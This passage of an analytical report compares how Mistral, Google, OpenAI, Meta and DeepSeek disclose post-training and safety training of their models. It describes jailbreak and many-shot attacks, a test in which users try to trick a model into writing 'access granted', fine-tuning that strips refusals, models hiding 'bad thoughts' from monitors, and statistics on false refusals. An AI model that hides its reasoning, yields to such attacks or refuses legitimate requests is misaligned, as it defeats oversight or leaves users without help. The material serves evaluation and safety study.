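Meta's and Alibaba's reports mostly lack this kind of ablation. DeepSeek had found that small models trained only with reinforcement learning fall behind distilled ones, but here the two methods performed about equally, and the combination was better than either on most tests. The combination scored lower in the last row, although the gap between 90.0 and 83.3 is only two of the 30 problems. AIME 2024 is also a poor test of Small in particular, because Mistral used it to choose the SFT checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began.

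In a separate experiment, Mistral fine-tuned Medium 3 on about 1.3 million R1 responses from the same public collections, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model matched DeepSeek's R1 on mathematics and code. R1 scored 70.0 on AIME 2025 and the released Magistral Medium scored 64.9, so Mistral could apparently have released a stronger model by training on a competitor's output.

### What didn't work

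Rastogi and colleagues report several failures, including an attempt to give partial credit for code. Because a program that failed even one of 20 tests earned nothing for correctness, Mistral discarded many groups in which every response failed. It tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed instead, and discarded a third as much data over 250 steps. But the final score on LiveCodeBench was 2% lower, perhaps because the partial reward encouraged incorrect programs.

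Mistral also tried adding an entropy bonus to the objective, the usual way of keeping entropy up. With a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only mathematics, and grew out of control with the same bonus when Mistral added code. The higher clipping limit worked in both cases. A KL penalty mainly hindered training. Mistral tried using a running average of the model's weights as the reference for that penalty, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand.

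Mistral also found limits to asynchronous training, which it used before Zhipu adopted it for GLM-5. Mistral sent new weights to the processors while they were still generating responses, so a long response could begin under one version of the model and end under another. Training became less stable with batches of 1,024 responses or fewer, and results got worse when Mistral split a batch into more than two updates. These findings could save another team several expensive runs, but they come mostly from models with 3 or 24 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones.

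### What Magistral withholds

Mistral did not release the 38,000 mathematics problems, the 35,000 code problems, Medium's traces or the training code. *Magistral* also omits the number of traces in Small's SFT data, the learning rates, the number of responses per group, and the length and compute of the main runs. It doesn't state the filters' cutoffs, so a reader can't tell how often a model had to solve a problem before Mistral considered it too easy.

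The largest omission is how Mistral post-trained the starting checkpoints. Both runs began with instruction-tuned assistants, Mistral Medium 3 and Mistral Small 3. "Reinforcement learning alone" therefore means only that Mistral added no reasoning traces in this run, and the starting model may already have been trained on some. DeepSeek's test with R1-Zero was cleaner because it started from a base model. Outsiders could most easily approximate the version of Small trained only with reinforcement learning, since they can download its starting weights and need no traces from Medium, but they would have to assemble their own problems.

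### Ministral 3 and its teachers

*Ministral 3*, by Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each released as a base model, an assistant and a reasoning model. The assistants first went through SFT in which they learned to match the token probabilities of Mistral Medium 3. (A later passage names the teacher as Medium 3.1.)

Mistral then applied an online form of DPO. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Ordinary DPO needs a definite winner, but Mistral weighted both possible outcomes by their probabilities. If $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, a loss of this type is

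$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, where $m$ is the margin between the two responses and $p$ is the reward model's probability that the preferred one is better. If $p$ is 60%, training stops pushing the responses apart once $m$ reaches about 0.41, whereas with a definite winner it would never stop. Meta discarded doubtful pairs when training Llama 3. Mistral also automatically counted any response stuck in an endless loop as the loser.

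The reasoning models started again from the base models and went through SFT, two stages of GRPO and online DPO. The first GRPO stage used problems covering mathematics, code and images. In the second, a language model checked each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the response met. Liu and colleagues refer readers to the Magistral report for the GRPO settings and the filtering of problems, so the details missing from that report are missing from theirs too.

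Mistral is fairly open about difficulties. Ordinary SFT made the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model repetitive and long-winded, which Mistral fixed by distilling from Magistral Small. Adding long reasoning traces to the assistant models' data improved their science and mathematics scores but made them ramble and backtrack in ordinary conversation. Online DPO did not significantly improve the smallest reasoning model's scores on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the DPO version because people preferred it in internal tests. *Ministral 3* does not give the size of any post-training dataset, or any figures to support its claim that preference-tuned teachers are "always substantially better".

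### Large 3 and Large 4

Mistral announced the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 alongside Ministral 3 in December 2025, but disclosed far less about the larger model. In its model card, Mistral calls the assistant "instruct post-trained". The European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues the openness of AI models, found no information on its fine-tuning data, no training code and no preprint. In 2026 Mistral merged the Magistral line into Mistral Small 4, a combined assistant and reasoning model. NVIDIA's model card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists the collection of the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

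Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026. In the launch post, Mistral said that it had used the same reinforcement-learning environment it sells to customers, and promised to share details of "our post-training methodology" as it worked towards releasing the weights. It released the weights on 29 October (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*), but does not appear to have published a technical report with them.

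Mistral credits the gains in coding since the preview to "three weeks of additional reinforcement learning", but doesn't disclose the tasks, rewards or algorithm. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, the model rose from 28% to 41%. But that test is one of three that made up the preview's average of 49.8% on a coding index, and the released model scored 48% on the index. Either the other two scores fell by an average of about 9 points or the index changed, and Mistral has published too little about the extra training for outsiders to tell which.

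## Gemma and gpt-oss

Google and OpenAI release open-weight models as well as selling closed flagship models. Both companies describe the post-training of their open models only briefly, and they are vaguest where it involves their closed ones. Google trained Gemma 3 with help from a larger model that it doesn't name. OpenAI describes the training of gpt-oss mainly by comparing it with that of o3, a closed reasoning model whose training method it hasn't published.

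### Gemma 3's teacher and rewards

*Gemma: Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology* (2024) reports that Google post-trained the first Gemma models with SFT and RLHF. For Gemma 2, Google added distillation from a larger model and averaged the weights of several trained versions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and covers post-training in about a page. Google first distilled each model from a "large IT teacher" (IT means instruction-tuned), then applied reinforcement learning. One of the papers the report cites for the distillation, by Agarwal and colleagues, is about student models that learn from their own mistakes. The distillation was therefore probably at least partly on-policy, like the distillation Meta later used for Muse Glimmer.

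Gemma 3 had already learned from a teacher in pretraining. For each token, Google sampled 256 candidates, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student to match those probabilities. Google also found that a small teacher gave better results than a large one after short training, but worse results after long training. A team replacing Google's teacher therefore can't assume that the strongest available model is the best choice. But the comparison measured how well the student predicted text, so the result may not hold for post-training.

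For reinforcement learning, Google scored general responses with reward models trained on human feedback, code by running it, and mathematics by checking against known answers. It wanted to improve helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability while reducing harmful responses, but it doesn't explain how it weighted the rewards against each other.

Google also filtered the post-training data to remove duplicates, unsafe or toxic responses, some personal information, and examples in which a model misidentifies itself. Such examples can arise when a different model wrote the response, which is why Meta removed them from Muse Glimmer's data. Google added examples that teach the model to hedge, to refuse when it might otherwise invent an answer, and to attribute claims to the text it has been given. Google reports that these additions improved factuality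 without harming other abilities, but does not give the number of examples or the scores.

### BOND, WARM and WARP

Google says it used "improved versions" of three methods in Gemma 3's reinforcement learning. Its researchers had published papers on all three in 2024.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, start from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a reward model picks the best. Suppose a model answers the train question correctly 25% of the time, and the reward model always recognizes the right answer. With four responses, the chance of a right answer is

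$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$$

The drawback is that the model must generate four responses to every question. BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains the model to produce, in one attempt, the responses that best-of-N would select. If the training worked perfectly, the model would be right 68% of the time with a single response.

BOND then repeats the process, starting from the improved model. If a model is right 68% of the time, best-of-four sampling raises that to 99%. Best-of-16 sampling from the original model would give the same result but would need 16 responses at once.

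To bring the model's distribution $\pi_\theta$ closer to the best-of-N distribution $\pi_{\text{BoN}}$, BOND minimizes a mixture of two KL divergences:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose best-of-N produces "3 hours 35 minutes" and "3 h 35 min" equally often, but the model writes the first wording 99% of the time. The left-hand divergence is about 1.61 and the right-hand one about 0.64. The left-hand term therefore pushes harder against dropping a good alternative, while the right-hand term mainly discourages responses that best-of-N would rarely select. Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 3 corresponds to the left-hand term alone.

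Sessa and colleagues report that BOND outperformed other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks when applied to Gemma models. But the method depends heavily on the reward model. If the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one, BOND makes the wrong answer more common just as efficiently.

Ramé and colleagues designed WARM (weight averaged reward models) to make such errors less likely. The developer trains several reward models from the same pretrained weights, with different settings or data order, and averages their weights into one model. Each model learns some accidental patterns from the preference data, and averaging tends to weaken patterns that only one of them learned. Running all the reward models and averaging their scores is another option, but it would take several times as much computing at every step. WARM can't remove a bias that all the models share, such as a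 preference for long responses learned from the annotators.

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), also by Ramé and colleagues, applies averaging to the assistant itself. The developer runs reinforcement learning several times from the same starting weights $\theta_0$. In each run, a KL penalty holds the model near a running average of its own recent weights. The developer then merges the resulting models into one set of weights, $\theta_{\text{merged}}$, and moves part of the way back towards the start:

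$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_0 + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}$$

With $\eta = 1$ the model keeps everything it learned from the rewards. A smaller $\eta$ preserves more of what the model knew before but lowers the reward. The next round starts from $\theta_{\text{new}}$.

Another team could implement all three methods from the published papers, but it would not know what Google improved, how many responses BOND compared, how many reward models or assistant models Google averaged, or how far Google moved the averaged assistant back towards the starting weights. Google also withholds the prompts, the size of the post-training dataset, the human feedback behind the reward models, and the name and size of the teacher model.

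Google credits its new post-training recipe with large gains. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 55.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Gemma 3 scored 89.0 at the same size and 75.6 with 4 billion parameters. But Google also changed the pretraining data and the architecture between the two generations. Its report includes experiments on attention, teacher size and image resolution, but none that removes a part of post-training. Google released the base and final models but no checkpoint from between distillation and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can compare the models before and after post-training but can't separate the effects of the two stages.

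### Gemma 4's thinking mode

According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, the Gemma 4 weights came out on 2 April 2026, about three months before Google's technical report on them. The family has five sizes, and Google DeepMind offers base and instruction-tuned versions under the Apache 2.0 licence.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) discloses less about post-training than the Gemma 3 report. Google writes that it used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and names one significant difference, a thinking mode in which the model reasons before it answers. The new report omits the earlier paragraphs on distillation, BOND, WARM, WARP and rewards, but repeats the one on data filtering word for word. Most of the remaining text explains how to format conversations and switch on the thinking mode.

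The benchmark scores rose most on tasks where thinking should help:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 20.8 | 89.2 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 80.0 | 44.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 110 | 2150 | 633 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 70.7 | 88.4 | 67.4 |

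Gemma 3 has no thinking mode, so the table compares a model that answers directly with models that reason first. Google does not give Gemma 4's scores on these tests with thinking switched off. Outsiders can run the tests both ways, but that would measure how much reasoning affects the scores, not reveal how Google trained the model to reason.

Google may have trained the thinking mode with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, or trained Gemma to imitate reasoning from a Gemini model (distillation), or combined the two. The difference matters to anyone planning to repeat the work, because distillation can take much less compute for small models, as Alibaba found with Qwen3. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has an effective size of 2.3 billion parameters but beats the much larger Gemma 3 on AIME. That would be unsurprising if E2B had learned from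 a strong teacher, but the score alone isn't enough to show that it did.

There are two other clues to how Google trained Gemma 4, both circumstantial. Gemma 4 shares a tokenizer with Gemini 2.5, so both divide text into the same tokens. This would make a Gemini model a convenient teacher, because a student can match a teacher's probabilities directly only if they use the same vocabulary. Also, 13 of the 20 people who wrote the BOND paper are among Gemma 4's core contributors, so Google may well have kept using that method.

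Google is much more specific about other parts of Gemma 4 than about its post-training. The report includes the number of chips used to pretrain each model, the dimensions of the image encoders and a step-by-step algorithm for resizing images. But Google has become less open about pretraining data as well as post-training. It gave the number of pretraining tokens for each size of Gemma 3, including 14 trillion for the largest, but Kili Technology points out that it gives no token counts for Gemma 4.

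### gpt-oss and the methods behind o3

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The models have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, respectively, and use only a small share for each token.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that post-training used "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3", meaning reinforcement learning (RL) on the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The training problems covered coding, mathematics, science "and more". The launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss*, compares the process to that of o4-mini and divides it into an SFT stage and a "high-compute RL stage". Both o3 and o4-mini are closed models, and readers can learn little from the comparisons without a description of how OpenAI trained them. Mistral's *Ministral 3* also refers readers to another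 model's training, but the Magistral report it cites describes the algorithm and the rewards.

OpenAI says gpt-oss has a personality similar to that of ChatGPT's models, and attributes this to shared reinforcement-learning techniques. SFT on responses from those models could have had the same effect. OpenAI doesn't identify who or what wrote the SFT responses in either the model card or the launch post.

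OpenAI documents the conversation format, called harmony, better than any other part of the training. Every message has a role, and the roles are ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. OpenAI taught the models this ranking by collecting examples of conflicting messages and training the models to follow the higher-ranked one. The format also divides the model's output into channels. If a user asks the train question, the model works out the journey time in the "analysis" channel and writes "3 hours 35 minutes" in the "final" channel, which the user sees. A third channel, "commentary", is for tool calls.

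OpenAI released code and a guide for the harmony format because the gpt-oss models perform poorly if developers get it wrong. For instance, developers should delete the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation before the model continues. An outside tester who left it in could underestimate the models' abilities.

Users of gpt-oss set reasoning effort to low, medium or high in the system message. On AIME 2025, without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4 at low effort, 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high. OpenAI reports that it trained the models to support the three levels but doesn't explain how. Meta and Moonshot at least outlined their methods for Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3.

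OpenAI also trained the models to use a web browser, a Python environment, and any function a developer defines. The models learned to work with or without these tools, depending on the system message. OpenAI published basic software for running each tool, but not the training tasks.

According to the card, OpenAI put no "direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought of either model. In earlier research, OpenAI had found that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Avoiding this pressure should make the reasoning more useful for monitoring the model, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain false or unsafe text and advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

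The gpt-oss recipe differs here from those of DeepSeek and Mistral, which both rewarded their models for keeping the reasoning in one language and so put direct pressure on what the models wrote in it. But OpenAI's word "direct" leaves room for other influences. A reward for the final answer also changes the reasoning, because training reinforces whatever came before a correct answer. A length penalty for low effort, if OpenAI used one, would also affect the reasoning, but would target its length rather than its content. The card doesn't explain whether OpenAI would count such a penalty as direct pressure.

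During post-training, OpenAI stored most of the weights in a compressed format that uses 4.25 bits per parameter, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. That format is almost the only post-training setting OpenAI discloses. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, but OpenAI doesn't separate pretraining from post-training, so readers can't compare the GPU hours of the "high-compute" stage with those DeepSeek published for R1. OpenAI also omits the number of SFT examples and reinforcement-learning problems, the rewards, the algorithm, the learning rates and the length of each stage.

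OpenAI released only the post-trained gpt-oss models. A team with the full post-training recipe would still lack the base models to apply it to. Outsiders also can't compare the weights before and after post-training, which they can do with Gemma.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content under a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes several closed models but no open-weight ones.

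### Protecting the flagship or writing for users

The three documents can be compared item by item:

| Item | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Released | Released | Withheld |
| Teacher | "Large", not named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | "Improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP | "Similar" to Gemma 3 | "Similar" to o3 |
| Rewards | Human feedback, code execution, known answers | Not described | Not described |
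| Training data | Filtering rules | The same rules | A few subject areas |
| Dataset sizes and learning rates | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Conversation format | Described with an example | Described with an example | Guide and code released |

The pattern fits the view that Google and OpenAI were protecting their flagship models. If Gemma's teacher is a Gemini model, a full account of the distillation would reveal something about Gemini. OpenAI says its training techniques for gpt-oss were similar to those for o3, so it could hardly publish the rewards and problems used to train gpt-oss without revealing much of how it trained o3.

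Developers with closed flagship models sometimes explain their methods anyway. Mistral published the reward formula for Magistral Medium, whose weights it did not release, and Meta identified its proprietary Muse Spark as Muse Glimmer's teacher. They may have had less to lose by disclosing this. Magistral Medium scored below DeepSeek's R1 on AIME 2025, and DeepSeek had already published the outline of R1's recipe. Google's papers on BOND, WARM and WARP show that it was also willing to publish algorithms, at least in 2024. It has most consistently withheld the data and the identity of the teacher model.

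The gaps may instead reflect the intended readers. OpenAI says it chose the term "model card" because many different organizations would build gpt-oss into their own systems. The card covers post-training in less than two pages, and safety testing and risk evaluation in nearly 20. A web version, *gpt-oss*, is on OpenAI's deployment safety site. The details OpenAI provides in full, such as the message format and the effort settings, are the ones developers need to run the models.

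This explanation is more useful to users than to risk assessors, who would also want to know what data and rewards shaped a model. When OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it had tested gpt-oss for misuse, it gave them unpublished details about its fine-tuning data, evidently because it thought they needed more than the public model card.

The intended readership explains Gemma 4's gaps less well. Google DeepMind says in the introduction that the report outlines the "pre-training and post-training recipe of Gemma 4", so by its own account it was writing for people interested in the recipe. Gemma 3's report was for the same kind of reader, and it named the methods and the sources of reward. Google has not explained the omissions, but it seems more likely to have been protecting methods that Gemma shares with Gemini than to have thought a reference to Gemma 3 was enough because little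 had changed. The second explanation gives no obvious reason why Google reprinted the filtering paragraph in full but dropped the methods, or why it left out how it trained the thinking mode, which was new.

The evidence for gpt-oss doesn't favour either explanation as clearly. OpenAI had no earlier gpt-oss card to remove details from, and a document written for users would omit most of the same things as one written to protect o3.

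## Safety training in the reports

Developers train their assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to answer others that only sound dangerous. They can disclose three things about this work: a policy, which defines the responses they consider unacceptable; a training step, which changes the weights so that the model follows the policy more often; and an evaluation result, which measures how often the finished model breaks the policy. Developers often don't distinguish between these. For example, a claim that a model "follows our safety policies" could refer to any of them, and only a description of the training step would help another team repeat the work.

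### Llama 3's two error rates

Meta gives the fullest account, in the safety chapter of its Llama 3 report. It measured safety with two rates:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{responses that break the policy}}{\text{adversarial prompts}} \qquad \text{false refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{borderline prompts}}$$

Adversarial prompts are meant to get a harmful response. Some ask for it directly, and others are jailbreaks, which are designed to get around the model's refusals. Borderline prompts sound risky but have a safe and helpful answer. In one of Meta's examples, the user wants to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta's tests contain over 4,000 prompts for each language or skill.

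A model can get its violation rate to zero by refusing every request, or its false refusal rate to zero by answering every request. Refusing half of all requests at random would halve the violation rate but raise the false refusal rate to at least 50%. To keep both rates low, safety training has to teach the model to distinguish prompts it should refuse from prompts it should answer.

Meta added both adversarial and borderline examples to the SFT data. Most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors. Their work contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where the policy was subtle, so Meta built AI-assisted tools to check it. Meta found that the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. It also generated more adversarial prompts automatically, and used more borderline examples in the risk areas it found hardest. Meta used a separate guideline for the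 tone of refusals.

Meta used adversarial and borderline prompts in DPO as well. It found that DPO worked particularly well when the preferred and rejected responses were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, or vector, and two vectors $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal when

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert} = 0$$

In practice this means that the two responses have little content in common, so the model gets a clear contrast to learn from.

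Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe, because larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial from borderline prompts. Meta therefore used a different mix of data for each size, but it doesn't state the proportions.

Safety training in English did not carry over well to other languages, so Meta collected safety data for each language. It also trained the model to resist attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers. Meta added SFT data in which the model behaves safely after such a prompt, and reports that this neutralized attacks with up to 256 harmful examples, with little effect on false refusals.

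Meta charts Llama's violation rate and its rate of refusing borderline prompts next to those of competitors it doesn't name. Without any added filter, the 405-billion-parameter Llama had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more borderline prompts. Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce these numbers because the tests are internal.

### What Llama Guard blocks and what it costs

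Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It checks the user's prompt, the model's response or both against 13 hazard categories, plus misuse of the tool that runs code. Across Meta's tests, it reduced violations by 65% on average.

Meta gives the effect of Llama Guard as a percentage change from the rates of the 405-billion-parameter model. To see what the English figures mean in practice, suppose that the model without a filter gives harmful responses to 100 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 borderline ones:

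| Filter | Change in violations | Change in false refusals | Harmful responses | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| Responses only | −75% | +25% | 25 | 125 |
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% | 24 | 195 |
| Both | −86% | +102% | 14 | 202 |

Filtering responses prevents 75 harmful responses but causes 25 wrong refusals. Filtering prompts as well prevents only 11 more harmful responses and causes 77 more wrong refusals. This is probably because the prompt filter checks only the prompt, so it blocks some that look dangerous but that the model would have answered safely. That trade-off might be acceptable for a children's app but not for an app whose users ask about drug doses.

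Real users would meet fewer false refusals than the last column shows, since Meta wrote the borderline prompts to be difficult. The increase in false refusals also varies by language. In French, filtering both prompts and responses reduced violations by 59% and raised false refusals by 29%.

Anyone can download Llama Guard, so other teams can reproduce this part of Meta's safety work exactly. They can't reproduce Llama 3's own safety training, because Meta withholds the data and the annotators' guidelines.

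### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Its helpfulness reward model learned from pairs of responses, but the safety model learned from one response at a time. If $s$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the usual loss for this kind of training is

$$-s \log \sigma(r) - (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

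where $r$ is the score the reward model gives. This suits safety better than pairs do. When both responses in a pair are harmful, the milder one still wins, whereas here both count as unsafe.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a safety reward model for general prompts from the safety dataset and a helpfulness reward model for those from the helpfulness dataset. A blanket refusal of a safety prompt would presumably earn a high reward, and the published reward formula has no penalty for unnecessary refusals. Meta's borderline prompts were meant to address such refusals.

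The safety reward model scored both R1's reasoning and its final answer, while the helpfulness reward model scored only the answer. DeepSeek therefore trained the content of R1's reasoning directly. OpenAI avoided doing this with gpt-oss so that developers could monitor the model's reasoning.

The peer-reviewed version of the paper includes a long safety evaluation and describes a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The service compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a prompt containing 11 safety standards, and it may then withdraw the response. The standards cover illegal activity, privacy and false medical advice, but also compliance with "local policies".

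DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions about sensitive topics, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o classified each response as unsafe, rejected (a bare refusal) or safe (a relevant answer that acknowledges the risks). The last column here is the remainder after subtracting the first two.

| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
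| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |

The filter removed about 187 unsafe responses and added about 243 rejections, so at least 56 of the new rejections replaced safe answers. DeepSeek doesn't report how often the filter interferes with harmless conversations, and these questions weren't designed to measure that.

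People who download R1 get the model in the first row, without the filter. The difference is even larger on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without the filter and 89.3 with it. DeepSeek says many of the failures involved copyright, such as writing out song lyrics on request. It advises developers who run R1 to add a similar filter and prints the full review prompt, which they could use with the downloadable V3, but they would have to write their own keyword list.

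DeepSeek concludes that R1 on its own is moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. But DeepSeek tested other companies' models together with any filters those companies used, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to R1.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Alibaba discloses very little about safety training. Harmlessness is one of the six labelling criteria for Qwen2.5's reward model, but Alibaba's account of Qwen3's general reinforcement learning doesn't mention refusals. Yet in DeepSeek's test, Qwen2.5 gave fewer unsafe responses than R1, V3 or GPT-4o, and it rejected few questions. Alibaba may well have done substantial safety training that it didn't describe, or Qwen may have learned the behaviour from responses written by other models.

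The Gemma 3 report is clearest about policy, listing the kinds of content the model should not produce: child sexual abuse material, harmful disclosure of personal information, hate speech and harassment, dangerous or malicious content, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. On training, Google says only that it filtered the pretraining data and used SFT and RLHF to steer the model away from such content. To evaluate the model, human raters judged its responses to synthetic adversarial prompts. Google describes the violation rate as low but doesn't give the number, and it doesn't report a false refusal rate.

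The paper on Mistral 7B, Mistral's first model, describes no safety training step. It offers a system prompt that asks the model to avoid harmful content, and reports that with this prompt the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in a test. To show that the model did not refuse too much, Mistral asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral 7B answered, while Meta's Llama 2 refused. One borderline prompt does not establish a false refusal rate. Anyone who runs the model can also delete the system prompt. The reward formula for Mistral's later Magistral models has no safety term, so any tendency to refuse would have come mainly from the assistants on which Mistral built them.

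### gpt-oss and its refusals

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the models to refuse requests through deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model learns to consider written safety policies before it answers. OpenAI doesn't give the number of training examples or the text of the policies.

The evaluation is much more detailed. On OpenAI's older set of harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe responses at least 96.7% of the time in every category. OpenAI considers this set too easy and added a harder one made of longer, more realistic conversations. The rate on the harder set ranged from 69.2% for non-violent illegal activity to 96.7% for sexual content involving minors. The results were similar to or better than those of the closed o4-mini in most categories.

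The gpt-oss model card reports safety scores that count every response that isn't unsafe as a success, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't publish a false refusal rate alongside them, so readers can't tell from the card whether gpt-oss distinguishes harmful requests from borderline ones or is simply cautious.

OpenAI also tested whether the models follow the instruction hierarchy, its ranking of message roles. The hierarchy matters for safety because a company that runs gpt-oss may put its own restrictions in the system message. In one test, the system message forbade the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to trick it into writing the phrase. The larger gpt-oss resisted 78.0% of the attempts and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the gap and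 suggests that developers fine-tune the models against the jailbreaks they encounter.

### How dangerous could gpt-oss become?

Anyone who can fine-tune an open model can train it to stop refusing requests, as well as to resist jailbreaks. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore built an unreleased version that was as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while general abilities stayed intact. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above human experts.

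OpenAI assessed whether the modified gpt-oss reached the company's threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The model did slightly better than o3 on one biology test but worse on the others and in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the threshold, and its internal advisory group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was too.

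The other question was whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the danger from open models that people could already download. The modified model was generally stronger in biology than those models, but often only slightly. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, when both could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues point out that they did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so the true gap is probably smaller.

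OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. This outside review makes the result more credible than an internal test alone. But the result is an estimate of what OpenAI could achieve in 2025, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better method.

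Wallace and colleagues criticize earlier open releases, including Llama 3 and Gemma, for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses. This is only partly fair to Meta, which also tested whether Llama 3 helped people carry out attacks. In its cybersecurity study, 62 employees attempted simulated attacks with and without the model, and Llama 3 made no significant difference. A similar study of planning chemical and biological attacks also found no significant benefit. But Meta does not say that it removed the model's refusals for either study, so the results may understate how much a modified Llama 3 would help.

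The developers' disclosures so far divide as follows:

| Model | Policy | Training step | Evaluation result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Hazard categories, but not the annotators' guidelines | SFT and DPO on adversarial and borderline prompts, no totals | Both error rates, on internal tests |
| R1 | The 11 standards used by the service's filter | Reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts | Unsafe and rejected responses, with and without the filter |
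| Qwen2.5 | Short labelling criteria | Reward model that includes harmlessness | None from Alibaba here, but DeepSeek tested it |
| Gemma 3 | List of prohibited content | SFT and RLHF, without details | "Low" violation rate, no figure |
| Mistral 7B | A system prompt | None described | Refusals of 175 unsafe requests |
| gpt-oss | Categories, but not the full policies | Deliberative alignment and instruction hierarchy, no totals | Unsafe responses and worst-case capability, no false refusals |

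### Independent tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

Outsiders found R1 less safe than DeepSeek's description of "moderate" suggests, though some of the comparisons were uneven. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania with 50 prompts from HarmBench. The paper reports that R1 blocked none of them. If R1 really had the 35% chance of a safe response that DeepSeek measured on HarmBench without its filter, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be

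$$0.65^{50} \approx 4 \times 10^{-10}$$

Bad luck can't explain the gap. The testers must have used harder prompts, added jailbreaks or graded the responses differently.

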